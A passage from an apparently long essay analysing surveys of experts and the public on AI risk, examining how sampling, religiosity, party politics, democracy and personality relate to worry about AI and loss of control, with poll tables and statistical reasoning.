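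Who answers a survey could distort the comparison in either direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case, the audience of a Harvard event on existential risk from AI. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The two groups answered slightly different questions more than two years apart, but people who attend an evening event about a danger are presumably more worried about it than most.

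Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 researchers to their survey in an email whose subject line mentioned AI risks, and only 1.5% took part. If the subject line mainly attracted worried researchers, the true gap between experts and voters is larger than the published one. Grace's team avoided this problem by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress.

Sceptics may also refuse to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

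Many people like Dietterich would have to be missing from the survey to change the median. A very small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions. If they all would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resemble those who answered, then for every 100 researchers contacted, 15 responded and 8.5 were missing sceptics. The true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers ((50 − 8.5)/91.5), which AI Impacts reports was also 5%. The mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 15%.

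Self-selection into the field is harder to rule out. People who find AI exciting are more likely to make a career of it, and people who dread it may choose another career or become safety researchers. This would explain why experts are much more positive about AI's benefits. In the German data, perceived risk was also less strongly linked with experts' overall view of AI than with the public's (β = -0.20 versus -0.36). But enthusiasm alone should make experts calmer about every risk, and they worry as much as the public about false information and bias and expect as much surveillance. In a 2025 survey by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

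Knowledge better explains this selective pattern. Experts see false and biased output in their own work, so they have good reason to worry about it. In 2023 and 2024, they also saw how often AI systems failed at simple tasks, which made a takeover seem remote. Pew's figures support this explanation, since 40% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would learn to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely.

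Experts may have worried less about losing control because the AI systems they knew were weak. If so, they should worry more as systems become more capable, and the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are the early signs one would expect. A new survey could test whether experts are still less worried than the public by asking academics and, anonymously, lab employees to respond to the German statement about human control.

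## Are religious people more worried?

Several studies have found that more religious people are somewhat warier of AI, but being religious doesn't seem to keep people from using it. In one pair of American surveys, those who prayed and attended services most often were the most likely to ask a chatbot for moral advice. Hardly any of these studies included questions about AI escaping human control.

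### Religiosity and seeing AI as a threat

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. The first measured AI anxiety in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 people in Chile. The second asked 411 religious Americans how much they saw AI as a threat. In both, more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI.

The American survey included no non-believers, so it compared more religious people with less religious ones. Leaving out one end of the range makes a link harder to detect, but it also means the result doesn't simply come from atheists being keen on technology.

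In a sample of 1,021 people, a correlation as small as about 0.06 would be statistically significant, but it would explain only 0.4% of the differences in anxiety. Other surveys suggest the true link is weak. Religiosity made little difference to concern in Palm and colleagues' survey, and no significant difference in Clearer Thinking's survey after controlling for spirituality and other traits.

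Two papers by the same Polish researchers seem to contradict each other. *The Relationship between Religiosity Level and Emotional Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Kozak and Fel, 2024) found that religious university students reported intense fear and anger about AI more often than irreligious or religiously indifferent students. But *Religion and Emotions Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Fel and Kozak, 2025) found the most intense and varied emotions among non-believers, while Christians' emotions were moderate and slightly positive.

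Part of the explanation may be that the 2024 paper compared levels of religiosity, while the 2025 paper compared religious affiliations. Many people who call themselves Christian rarely pray or go to church. The 2025 paper also pooled 1,088 students in Poland with 1,010 in the United Kingdom. About two-thirds of the Christians were in Poland, and about two-thirds of the non-believers were in the UK. If UK students feel more strongly about AI for reasons unrelated to religion, the difference would wrongly appear to come from non-belief in the pooled comparison.

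### Why might religion make people wary?

*God or the Machine?* tested three possible mediators, meaning traits through which religiosity might affect views of AI. The first is moral progressivism, roughly holding socially liberal moral views, which tends to be less common among devout people. The second is the belief that God created humans in his own image, which gives them a special status that a machine that thinks and talks might seem to threaten. The third is aversion to "playing God", the feeling that people shouldn't take on powers that belong to God or nature. The paper concludes that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape how religiosity relates to views of AI.

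None of the three is really about losing control. Someone who believes that only God should create minds could object to an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly. Answers to a question about whether AI is a threat may therefore reflect a moral objection to building it as well as fear of what it might do.

A mediation analysis divides the link between a predictor and an outcome into two parts:

$$c = c' + ab$$

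Here c is the total link between religiosity and seeing AI as a threat. The coefficient a links religiosity to the mediator, and b links the mediator to seeing AI as a threat among equally religious people. Their product, ab, is the indirect part. The rest, c′, is the direct part, which the mediator doesn't account for.

Suppose that religiosity correlates with aversion to playing God at 0.4, that this aversion correlates with seeing AI as a threat at 0.5, and that religiosity is linked to seeing AI as a threat only through this aversion. Religiosity would then correlate with seeing AI as a threat at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A researcher might conclude that religion teaches people not to play God, and that they see AI as a threat as a result.

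The same three correlations would appear even if religion didn't teach people to dislike interference with nature. Some people may dislike it from an early age, and this could draw them to religion and separately put them off AI. The correlation between religiosity and threat would again be 0.4 × 0.5. A survey that questions people only once can't distinguish these two cases, however large the sample.

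Mediation analysis is better at ruling out explanations than confirming them. An aversion to playing God, for example, could hardly explain why religious people are warier of AI if devout people were no more averse than others, or if the aversion had no link with views of AI. To show that a mediator explains the effect, researchers would need to change it in an experiment, or at least measure it before people formed their attitudes to AI.

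### Religious people and AI advice

Zheng, Law and colleagues found in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that ordinary believers were more open to AI advice than non-believers, although religious institutions have often warned against relying on AI. The paper mentions that the Vatican has cautioned against putting artefacts in God's place, and that an AI "priest" on a Catholic website lost its clerical title within two days of its launch.

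Researchers surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. Participants said how often they asked a chatbot for moral advice, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Their answers correlated with how religious they considered themselves (r = 0.21 and 0.27), and more strongly with how often they prayed and attended services (r = 0.31 and 0.33).

Age, education, income, social status and politics explained little of the link between religious behaviour and seeking advice from AI. After controlling for these factors, each extra point on the seven-point religious behaviour scale was associated with a score 0.30 points higher on the advice scale in both surveys. Someone at the top of the religious scale would therefore score about 1.8 points higher on the advice scale than someone at the bottom.

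The main mediator was a general habit of seeking moral advice. In the first survey, it accounted for 81% of the link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots. But Zheng and colleagues tested seven mediators one at a time, and the shares add up to about 250% because the mediators overlap and account for much of the same link. When the researchers put three of them into one model, the advice-seeking habit accounted for about 70% of the link and seeing chatbots as moral authorities for about 20%.

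Even the 70% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured the habit by asking how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources, with the same answer options as the question about chatbots. The result partly means that people who often seek moral advice elsewhere also seek it from chatbots. The role of authority is also doubtful, because more religious people in the second survey were not significantly more likely to see chatbots as moral authorities once the researchers controlled for demographic traits and politics (p = 0.18).

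Zheng and colleagues argue that believers may be both wary of AI and open to it, but they measured only openness. The idea is still plausible. A believer might ask a chatbot how to settle a family quarrel and still fear what a far more powerful system would do. In NORC's poll, many occasional users trusted AI's information but expected AI to make society worse. Palm and colleagues found that religious people were slightly more concerned about AI but no less supportive of developing it.

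### Does thinking about God make people trust AI?

Experiments can avoid some of the problems of surveys by having people think about God and checking whether their choices change. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight such experiments with 2,462 participants. Participants who had thought about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations for things such as food, mutual funds and dental procedures, and relied less on human advisers.

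Karataş and Cutright's explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. They also tested whether people trust AI because it seems mysterious, like God, but found no support for this.

The effect has not replicated well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. None of the effects was statistically different from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as a failure and gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments. A correlation of 0.03 explains less than 0.1 per cent of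 the variation between people.

Karataş and Cutright (2024) defended their original finding in *Reply to Moore et al*. As its subtitle indicates, they pointed to differences in how well participants followed the instructions and in how they already felt about AI. Both could matter, because people who ignore a request to think about God won't show its effect, and attitudes to AI may have shifted after ChatGPT's release. But limiting the analysis to people who followed the instructions would weaken the benefit of random assignment, since those who write carefully about God may differ from those who write carefully about something else.

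Moore and colleagues could not explain why the effect did not appear, and they did not repeat the other three experiments. A separate test in Japan also didn't support the original claim. In *How thinking about God transforms self recognition and AI preferences*, Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had people write about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God made people feel smaller, as predicted, but didn't change how they saw human imperfection or how much they favoured AI. The two studies had only 168 and 120 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect.

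Another effect of thinking about God has failed to replicate. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two repeat experiments, with 1,104 participants in all, testing the claim that reminders of God make people take more risks. Neither found the effect.

Karataş and Cutright also linked religion to the use of automated financial advisers, using data on 53,563 people in 21 countries. That result doesn't depend on their experiments, but it is a correlation, and countries and people that differ in religion also differ in many other ways. Accepting an algorithm's choice of fund is also very different from being calm about an AI takeover.

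### Why spirituality might matter more than religiosity

In the Clearer Thinking survey, spirituality was the only trait with a notable link to concern about superintelligence (r = 0.20). Travis M. tested many pairs of traits and concerns, but this link is still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between spirituality and religiosity may be smaller than it seems, though, because religiosity's correlation may have been just below his cut-off of 0.15. If the two traits correlate at 0.6, for example, the difference would be statistically significant only if religiosity's correlation with this concern were below about 0.11.

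If the difference is real, it may be because spiritual people find it easier to imagine a machine with a mind. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which religion and spirituality were most strongly associated with seeing the world as "alive". In their second survey, people who prayed and attended services more often were more inclined to see chatbots as humanlike (β = 0.22). Someone who senses minds and intentions in nature may easily believe that an AI could want power. This could apply to religious people too, but spirituality may be the better measure of this outlook.

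Fel and Kozak cite a survey of 4,049 people in the United States and Japan in which the Japanese had more positive attitudes to AI robots. Under this explanation, the Japanese should be more afraid of intelligent machines, because animism, the belief that natural objects have spirits, has long been part of Japanese religion. People who see minds everywhere may also expect those minds to be friendly.

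Organised religion could also reassure people in a way that spirituality alone doesn't. Believers who are sure that God decides humanity's fate may doubt that a machine could end it. In the mediation formula, ab and c′ would then have opposite signs. If religiosity raised concern by 0.10 through aversion to playing God (ab) but lowered it by 0.10 through trust in God's plan (c′), the total link would be zero, even though religion affected concern in both ways. No study seems to have tested this for superintelligence, but research on beliefs about the end of the world gives the idea some support.

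### Beliefs about the end of the world

The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues measured beliefs about the end of the world among American Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and non-religious people. They also asked about global economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. According to the University of British Columbia article *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action against it. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

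Two believers who both expect the world to end can therefore react in opposite ways. A measure of religiosity would group them together, and their answers about risk could cancel out. Beliefs about who or what will cause the end should predict concern better than religiosity does.

Billet told DW that some people find global threats easier to bear because they believe they have a role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards. They may consider a catastrophe likely without being distressed by it. This is another reason to ask about concern and likelihood separately.

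UC Irvine reports that the beliefs generally declined with age, but remained stable or grew stronger among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. Older people in a survey might therefore be calmer about the end of humanity overall, but not among evangelicals.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), an account of the research, mentions AI as one of the threats, but technology was only one of the five risk categories. Someone who already expects AI to wipe out humanity would also agree that the end is near and that humans are causing it, since humans build AI. That person's belief about the end of the world is their fear of AI, stated more generally. Belief in divine control doesn't have this problem, so it is the more useful predictor to test against fear of an AI takeover.

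### Does AI make people less religious?

Religion may affect attitudes to AI, as discussed so far, but exposure to automation may also weaken religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys from 68 countries between 2006 and 2019 with data on industrial robots. The share of people who called religion an important part of their daily life fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots (one standard deviation above average) and barely changed in countries with few (one standard deviation below). Wealth, population size and the spread of phones and electricity did not explain the difference.

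Jackson and colleagues found similar patterns across 110 American metropolitan areas and among individuals in New Zealand and Indonesia. In the New Zealand data, which covered 69,021 people over 11 years, people who worked in jobs exposed to AI were more likely to lose their belief in God. They argue that people turn to religion partly for help with practical problems such as illness and bad harvests, and need it less when machines seem able to solve them.

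*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* also reports an experiment, which allows a firmer conclusion about cause. In it, 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or other sciences. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction more, at least temporarily. Given the trouble with the God experiments, though, this result deserves some caution because it comes from a single study of a brief prompt.

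If exposure to AI makes people both less religious and less worried, religious people will be more worried on average even if religion has no effect on worry. If, for example, exposure correlates with religiosity at -0.2 and with worry at -0.3, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.06 between religiosity and worry (-0.2 × -0.3), just enough to reach significance in the Chilean sample. Exposure could therefore explain a very weak link between religiosity and worry, but probably not a strong one. The low reported rate of religious decline also suggests that exposure has only a modest effect on religiosity.

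Worry could also make people more religious. Jackson and colleagues cite research showing that religiosity rises after wars and natural disasters, and that Christians pray more when they fall ill or run short of money. Someone frightened by news of rogue AI agents might start going to church for comfort. A panel survey could test all these possibilities by checking whether changes in a person's religiosity come before or after changes in their use of AI and their worry about it.

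### Which faiths and countries?

Most of the people in this research were Christians or non-believers. Zheng and colleagues balanced their samples by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, but more than half of the participants in each survey were Christian, and only four were Muslim and four Jewish. We can learn almost nothing from their results about how Muslims, Jews, Hindus or Buddhists see AI.

Fel and Kozak surveyed 167 Muslims, nearly all in the UK, but combined them with every other non-Christian group. Their percentages work out only if that category includes Jehovah's Witnesses, who consider themselves Christian. An average across such a mixed group is hard to interpret.

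Studies that compare faiths tend to find more wariness among Christians, Jews and Muslims than among followers of Eastern religions. Fel and Kozak describe an experiment with almost 500 students in which Jews and Christians were more anxious about humanlike robots than followers of other religions and non-religious people. They also cite a study in which young Muslims and Christians were more sensitive than Buddhists to AI collecting data about their emotions without their knowledge, though this is a concern about privacy rather than loss of control.

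Comparisons between countries such as Japan and the United States are even harder to interpret, because the countries differ in far more than religion. A more informative survey would compare people of different faiths within one country, such as Christians, Muslims and Hindus in India, and ask them separately about misuse of AI and loss of control.

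## Does political orientation predict concern?

In the United States, political orientation predicts concern about AI, but the direction reversed in about five years. Around 2021, conservatives were warier of AI than liberals. By mid-2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned, and in 2026 Democrats have been much more likely than Republicans to say they are very concerned. It is still unclear whether either side is more afraid of losing control to AI.

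### Why conservatives were warier in 2021

Castelo and Ward's *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports five online studies. In the first, 400 people rated from 0 to 100 how risky it is to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. They also rated how socially conservative they were. The table gives the standardised coefficients for conservatism, with age, sex, education and income held fixed.

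| Use of AI | Perceived risk | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| Driverless cars | +0.22 | −0.19 |
| AI in general | +0.08 (ns) | −0.15 |

Castelo and Ward propose that conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty, so they see more risk in AI and feel less comfortable with it. Perceived risk accounted for about four-fifths of the link between conservatism and discomfort with driverless cars, but only about a quarter of the link for AI in general.

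The general question is more relevant here because participants answered it after reading that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. Conservatives were less comfortable with AI in general, but they did not see significantly more risk in it.

If conservatives worry about AI because they are sensitive to risk, their concern should depend on the stakes. Castelo and Ward tested this by randomly assigning 502 people to answer questions about either AI that drives a car or AI that recommends music. More conservative people saw more risk in AI driving a car (β = 0.27) but not in AI recommending music (β = 0.04). *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes later research in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept AI's suggestions for films, music and recipes.

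Another of the five studies is weaker than it looks. In it, 417 people rated their trust in AI for 27 tasks, and conservatism predicted slightly lower trust for the important ones (β = -0.04, p < 0.001). A coefficient that small explains less than 0.2% of the variance and would need nearly 7,000 independent answers to reach that p-value. The analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings as independent, but someone who trusts AI to fly a plane will probably also trust it to drive a train.

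Another explanation, given in University College Dublin's *Conservatives less accepting of new technology due to traditional morals* (2024), is that conservatives resist innovations they see as impure or as a threat to tradition and social order. If so, arguments that appeal to these values might persuade them. Castelo and Ward tested this twice with texts in favour of AI in healthcare. In the second test, 188 conservatives read a text that appealed either to purity, tradition and patriotism or to fairness and care. Their average support was nearly the same, at 6.23 and 6.26 respectively. This doesn't refute the moral explanation, because a technology can offend people's values even if its promoters appeal to those values.

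Castelo and Ward studied only AI for particular tasks, and conservatism by itself never explained more than about 5% of the differences in perceived risk or comfort. If the theory is right, conservatives should be especially afraid of an AI takeover because the stakes are so high, but they did not test this.

### From a Republican lead to a Democratic one

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Between 2023 and June 2025, the concerned share fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats, closing a 13-point gap.

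Other research published in 2025 also found little overall difference by political orientation. Neither Palm and colleagues nor Clearer Thinking found a significant link between politics and general concern, though conservatives worried less about inequality and bias. In an April 2025 poll reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten humanity's future, and both parties were similarly apprehensive about AI. That same month, a Quinnipiac University Poll found only a small partisan gap in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Rasmussen Reports (2025) also found a small gap in a spring survey of 1,067 likely voters, conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank.

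The 2026 polls look different. The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats held this view, but only about half of Republicans did. YouGov (2026) had asked a similar question four months earlier. A later survey, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026), asked how serious the risks of AI are.

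The table shows how the two parties answered in each poll. A positive gap means that Democrats were more worried.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 | Anderson and Bishop |
| April 2025 | More harm than good in daily life | 50% | 46% | +4 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| April–May 2025 | Very concerned | 34% | 28% | +6 | Rasmussen Reports |
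| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| March 2026 | Very concerned | 49% | 28% | +21 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 | YouGov |
| 18–21 September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 | YouGov |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about +25 | Ortutay and Sanders |

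### Has a partisan gap really opened?

The table could give a false impression of change because different questions produce different gaps. The three questions about strong worry are the easiest to compare. Between spring 2025 and September 2026, the share of Republicans who chose the strongest answer stayed at 28–29%, while the share of Democrats rose from 34% to 53%. Rasmussen's six-point gap could be due to chance, but Quinnipiac's 21-point gap could not, because its margin of error would be about nine points even if each party made up only 30% of the sample.

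Strong worry exaggerates the difference a little, because many Republicans chose the next answer down. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. If concern follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party, the distance between the party averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(0.49) - \Phi^{-1}(0.28) \approx -0.03 - (-0.58) \approx 0.56$$

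Φ⁻¹ converts a share of people into a position on the bell curve. Using the shares who were at least somewhat concerned gives a slightly smaller gap between the parties, 0.46 standard deviations. The party gap of about half a standard deviation was larger than the gap between women and men in the same poll, which was about 0.3. Still, if one Democrat and one Republican were picked at random, the Republican would be the more concerned of the two more than a third of the time.

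The sudden partisan gap over the pace of AI is less certain. About an eighth of YouGov's respondents had no opinion, compared with almost none of AP-NORC's, but this explains little of the change. Among people with an opinion, about 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. Between the two polls, that share hardly changed among Democrats but fell by about 20 points among Republicans. Either many Republicans changed their minds over the summer or the two organisations reached different kinds of Republicans.

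A question about the pace of AI also doesn't quite measure worry about it. Kelly Opp, a Republican from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". People can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about data centres or jobs, without fearing a loss of control over it.

A real gap between the parties in strong concern probably opened between mid-2025 and March 2026, mainly because Democrats became more worried. Results by party from the same pollster asking the same question would be firmer evidence. Pew repeated its question in June 2026, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age, not party. Overall, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier. The gap could still have grown while the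 total stayed steady, because a ten-point rise among Democrats and a ten-point fall among Republicans would roughly cancel out.

### What Democrats are more worried about

Democrats are also more worried about losing work to AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. But the two parties trusted AI's information about equally in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time. Democrats' extra worry seems to be about AI's effects on society rather than the accuracy of chatbots.

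Republicans may worry more than Democrats about some forms of misuse. Rasmussen asked whether AI would be used more to empower individuals or to control them, and 43% of Republicans expected control, compared with 38% of Democrats. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but most of the other party differences go in the opposite direction.

Concern about losing control of AI does not clearly divide the parties. In AP-NORC's poll, most Democrats and most Republicans considered it important to keep AI under human control, but people can want that without being alarmed. If Democrats worry more about AI in general, they should also be more afraid of a takeover, but a poll would have to ask about that fear directly to show whether they are.

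Republicans also rate AI's abilities more highly. In YouGov's late-spring poll, 42% of them said that AI thinks and reasons at least as well as humans, and about as many said it does so less well. Democrats were more likely to say it does so less well. Researchers who expected very capable AI worried more about existential risk, but Republicans seem less alarmed despite their higher estimates of AI's ability. Among Republicans, 46% expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 28% negatively.

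AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. In the Pew survey three months earlier, by contrast, 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited. YouGov had found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right (28% versus 18%). Party explains little of AP-NORC's age difference. In Rasmussen's sample, voters under 30 had preferred Kamala Harris to Donald Trump by 48% to 38% in 2024, and voters 65 and over by 48% to 47%. Because the age groups voted so similarly, a 25-point gap between the parties would produce an age gap of only about one point.

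### Temperament, ideology or leaders?

Attitudes to change and risk can't easily explain the reversal. If conservatives are warier because they dislike uncertainty, they should have been warier in 2026 too, since temperament doesn't usually change within five years. Republicans may have become calmer because AI grew more familiar, but that wouldn't explain why Democrats became more worried.

Castelo and Ward measured conservatism, while most polls record party affiliation, and the two don't always match. In Rasmussen's poll, 33% of conservatives and 30% of liberals were very concerned, although Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a conservative temperament could still raise concern while something else about being a Republican lowers it.

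Views on regulation and business might be that other influence. NatCen (2025), a British research organisation, summarises American evidence that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to doubt dangers that would justify more of it. As governments began to discuss limits on AI, conservatives may therefore have started to play down risks they had previously accepted. But Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans favoured regulating AI, compared with 56% of Democrats.

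Castelo and Ward acknowledge that conservatives may also have distrusted AI because they saw its main developers, such as Google and Facebook, as liberal and hostile to their views. If so, Republicans would worry less about AI when they came to like the companies more, even if their views of the technology stayed the same. To test this, a survey would need to measure opinions of the companies separately from fear of what AI might do.

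Third, people may take cues from party leaders. Few voters have time to study AI policy, so many may adopt the position of a politician they trust or reject that of one they dislike. President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing down AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Republicans in AP-NORC's poll were more likely than Democrats to give high importance to economic growth and competition with countries like China, which matches his argument.

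The clearest evidence that party differences may depend on who is in power comes from trust in regulators. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. Only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 54% of Democrats. If a general dislike of government explained the gap, Republicans would have trusted both regulators less than Democrats did. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that Democrats were also more sceptical of the US government's ability to regulate AI in a February 2026 survey. Both surveys measured trust in government rather than fear of AI.

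Reactions to Trump explain the timing of changes in concern less well. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, so opposition to Trump can't have caused most of that rise. The partisan gap in strong concern was already large by March 2026, six months before AP-NORC's poll. Trump's stance could more plausibly explain why Republicans seem to have become less worried about the pace of AI between June and September.

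Even there, the cue may have reinforced an existing difference. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters chose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred caution, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid advancement. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Republicans may have found the argument about China persuasive because it fitted their existing views of foreign policy, not because Trump made it.

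Opinions of Trump did not neatly predict concern about AI in spring 2025. In Rasmussen's poll, 35% of people who strongly approved of him were very concerned about AI, as were 35% of those who strongly disapproved. The share was 19% among those who somewhat approved and 26% among those who somewhat disapproved. People who chose the strongest answer about Trump, for or against him, were apparently more likely to choose the strongest answer about AI too. Repeating the comparison now would show whether his supporters have since become less concerned than his opponents.

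Voters also lack clear signals about which party to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small advantage. Two weeks later, Democrats led on the issue by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). AP-NORC found that about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. If Republicans and Republican-leaning adults make up 45% of all adults, at least a quarter of them must disapprove, even if everyone else does too.

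Leaders' cues are probably the best explanation for attitudes to regulators, and a plausible one for the sudden gap over pace. None of the three mechanisms explains well why Democrats became so much more worried. A panel survey could show whether people's views of AI changed after their party's leaders took a position. Researchers could test the effect of these cues more directly by telling a random half of Republicans and Democrats about Trump's position before asking everyone how much they fear losing control.

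### Do politics matter in the same way elsewhere?

Political views are also linked to attitudes to AI outside the United States, but the links may depend on local parties and leaders. NatCen describes research in which political attitudes had small but statistically significant links with preferences about the use and regulation of driverless cars and AI assistants, though these preferences are weak evidence about fear of an AI takeover.

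Comparisons between countries mostly concern political systems rather than individual beliefs. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) uses answers from 48,340 adults in 47 countries and compares each country's averages with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, considered it less trustworthy and trusted it less. The table shows how much lower each average was for every extra point on the index.

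| Attitude | No controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (ns) |

Controlling for factors such as national income, age, education, and AI knowledge and training shrinks each link by 60–75%, so most of the apparent effect of democracy comes from other differences between countries. Kiss and Rosa-García also found that people in many poorer but fast-growing countries are more positive about AI, and that accounting for democracy cut this difference by 35–40%.

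The remaining link held up when the analysis used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when it left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. But the full model estimates 11 coefficients from only 47 countries, which leaves a lot of room for error. People under authoritarian governments may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes, even in an online survey. A link between national averages may also not hold for individuals. Supporters of democracy within a country could be less worried about AI than its opponents, even if democratic countries are more worried overall.

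Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to unexplained decisions by the authorities may more easily accept unexplained decisions by a machine, and that deference to authority could make people more willing to accept AI. In the United States, many researchers would expect deference to be more common among conservatives, who were warier of AI in 2021. These claims are compatible if deferential people adopt their leaders' views of AI.

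A study of 4,004 people in eight European countries, which Kiss and Rosa-García summarise, fits this idea. People in flawed democracies had a more positive overall attitude to AI than people in full democracies and trusted government bodies more, but they did not trust AI systems more.

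## Which personality traits and beliefs go with fear of AI?

People who trust others less, believe in conspiracies or dislike uncertainty tend to be somewhat warier of AI, but no single trait explains more than about a tenth of the variation in how wary people are. Most of this research measures dislike of AI in general, which is a poor guide to fear of losing control over it. Respect for authority is the trait most clearly linked with anxiety about runaway AI, but the evidence for that link comes from one fairly small Chinese sample.

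### Disliking AI and fearing it

Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 Americans about their fear of the technological singularity and their views of AI. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Seven statements measured fear of it, including concern that AI will "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable". Four other questions measured how good, favourable, positive and safe people considered AI.

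People with a better opinion of AI were less afraid of the singularity, but the correlation was only -0.30, so opinion explained 9% of the variation in fear. Both scales were very reliable, so random error can't explain the weak correlation. Plenty of people must like AI but fear the singularity, or dislike AI without fearing the singularity.

Women were also more afraid than men. If one woman and one man were picked at random, the woman would be more afraid about 63 times in 100, compared with 53 times for fear of a "cybernetic revolt" in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. The first figure comes from only 159 participants, so it only slightly strengthens the evidence for a gender gap.

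The low correlation between dislike and fear limits what most personality studies can reveal. Suppose that a trait T correlates with attitude to AI (A), and that attitude correlates with fear of losing control (F). The correlation between trait and fear can then lie anywhere between the limits

$$r_{TA}\,r_{AF} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{TA}^2)(1-r_{AF}^2)}$$

If a trait correlates with attitude at -0.22, one of the stronger results in this research, its correlation with fear could be anywhere from about -0.86 to 1.00, so its link with dislike is almost no guide to its link with fear. If the trait affected fear only through attitude, its correlation with fear would be -0.22 × -0.30, or 0.07, and it would explain less than half a per cent of the differences in fear.

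### The Big Five

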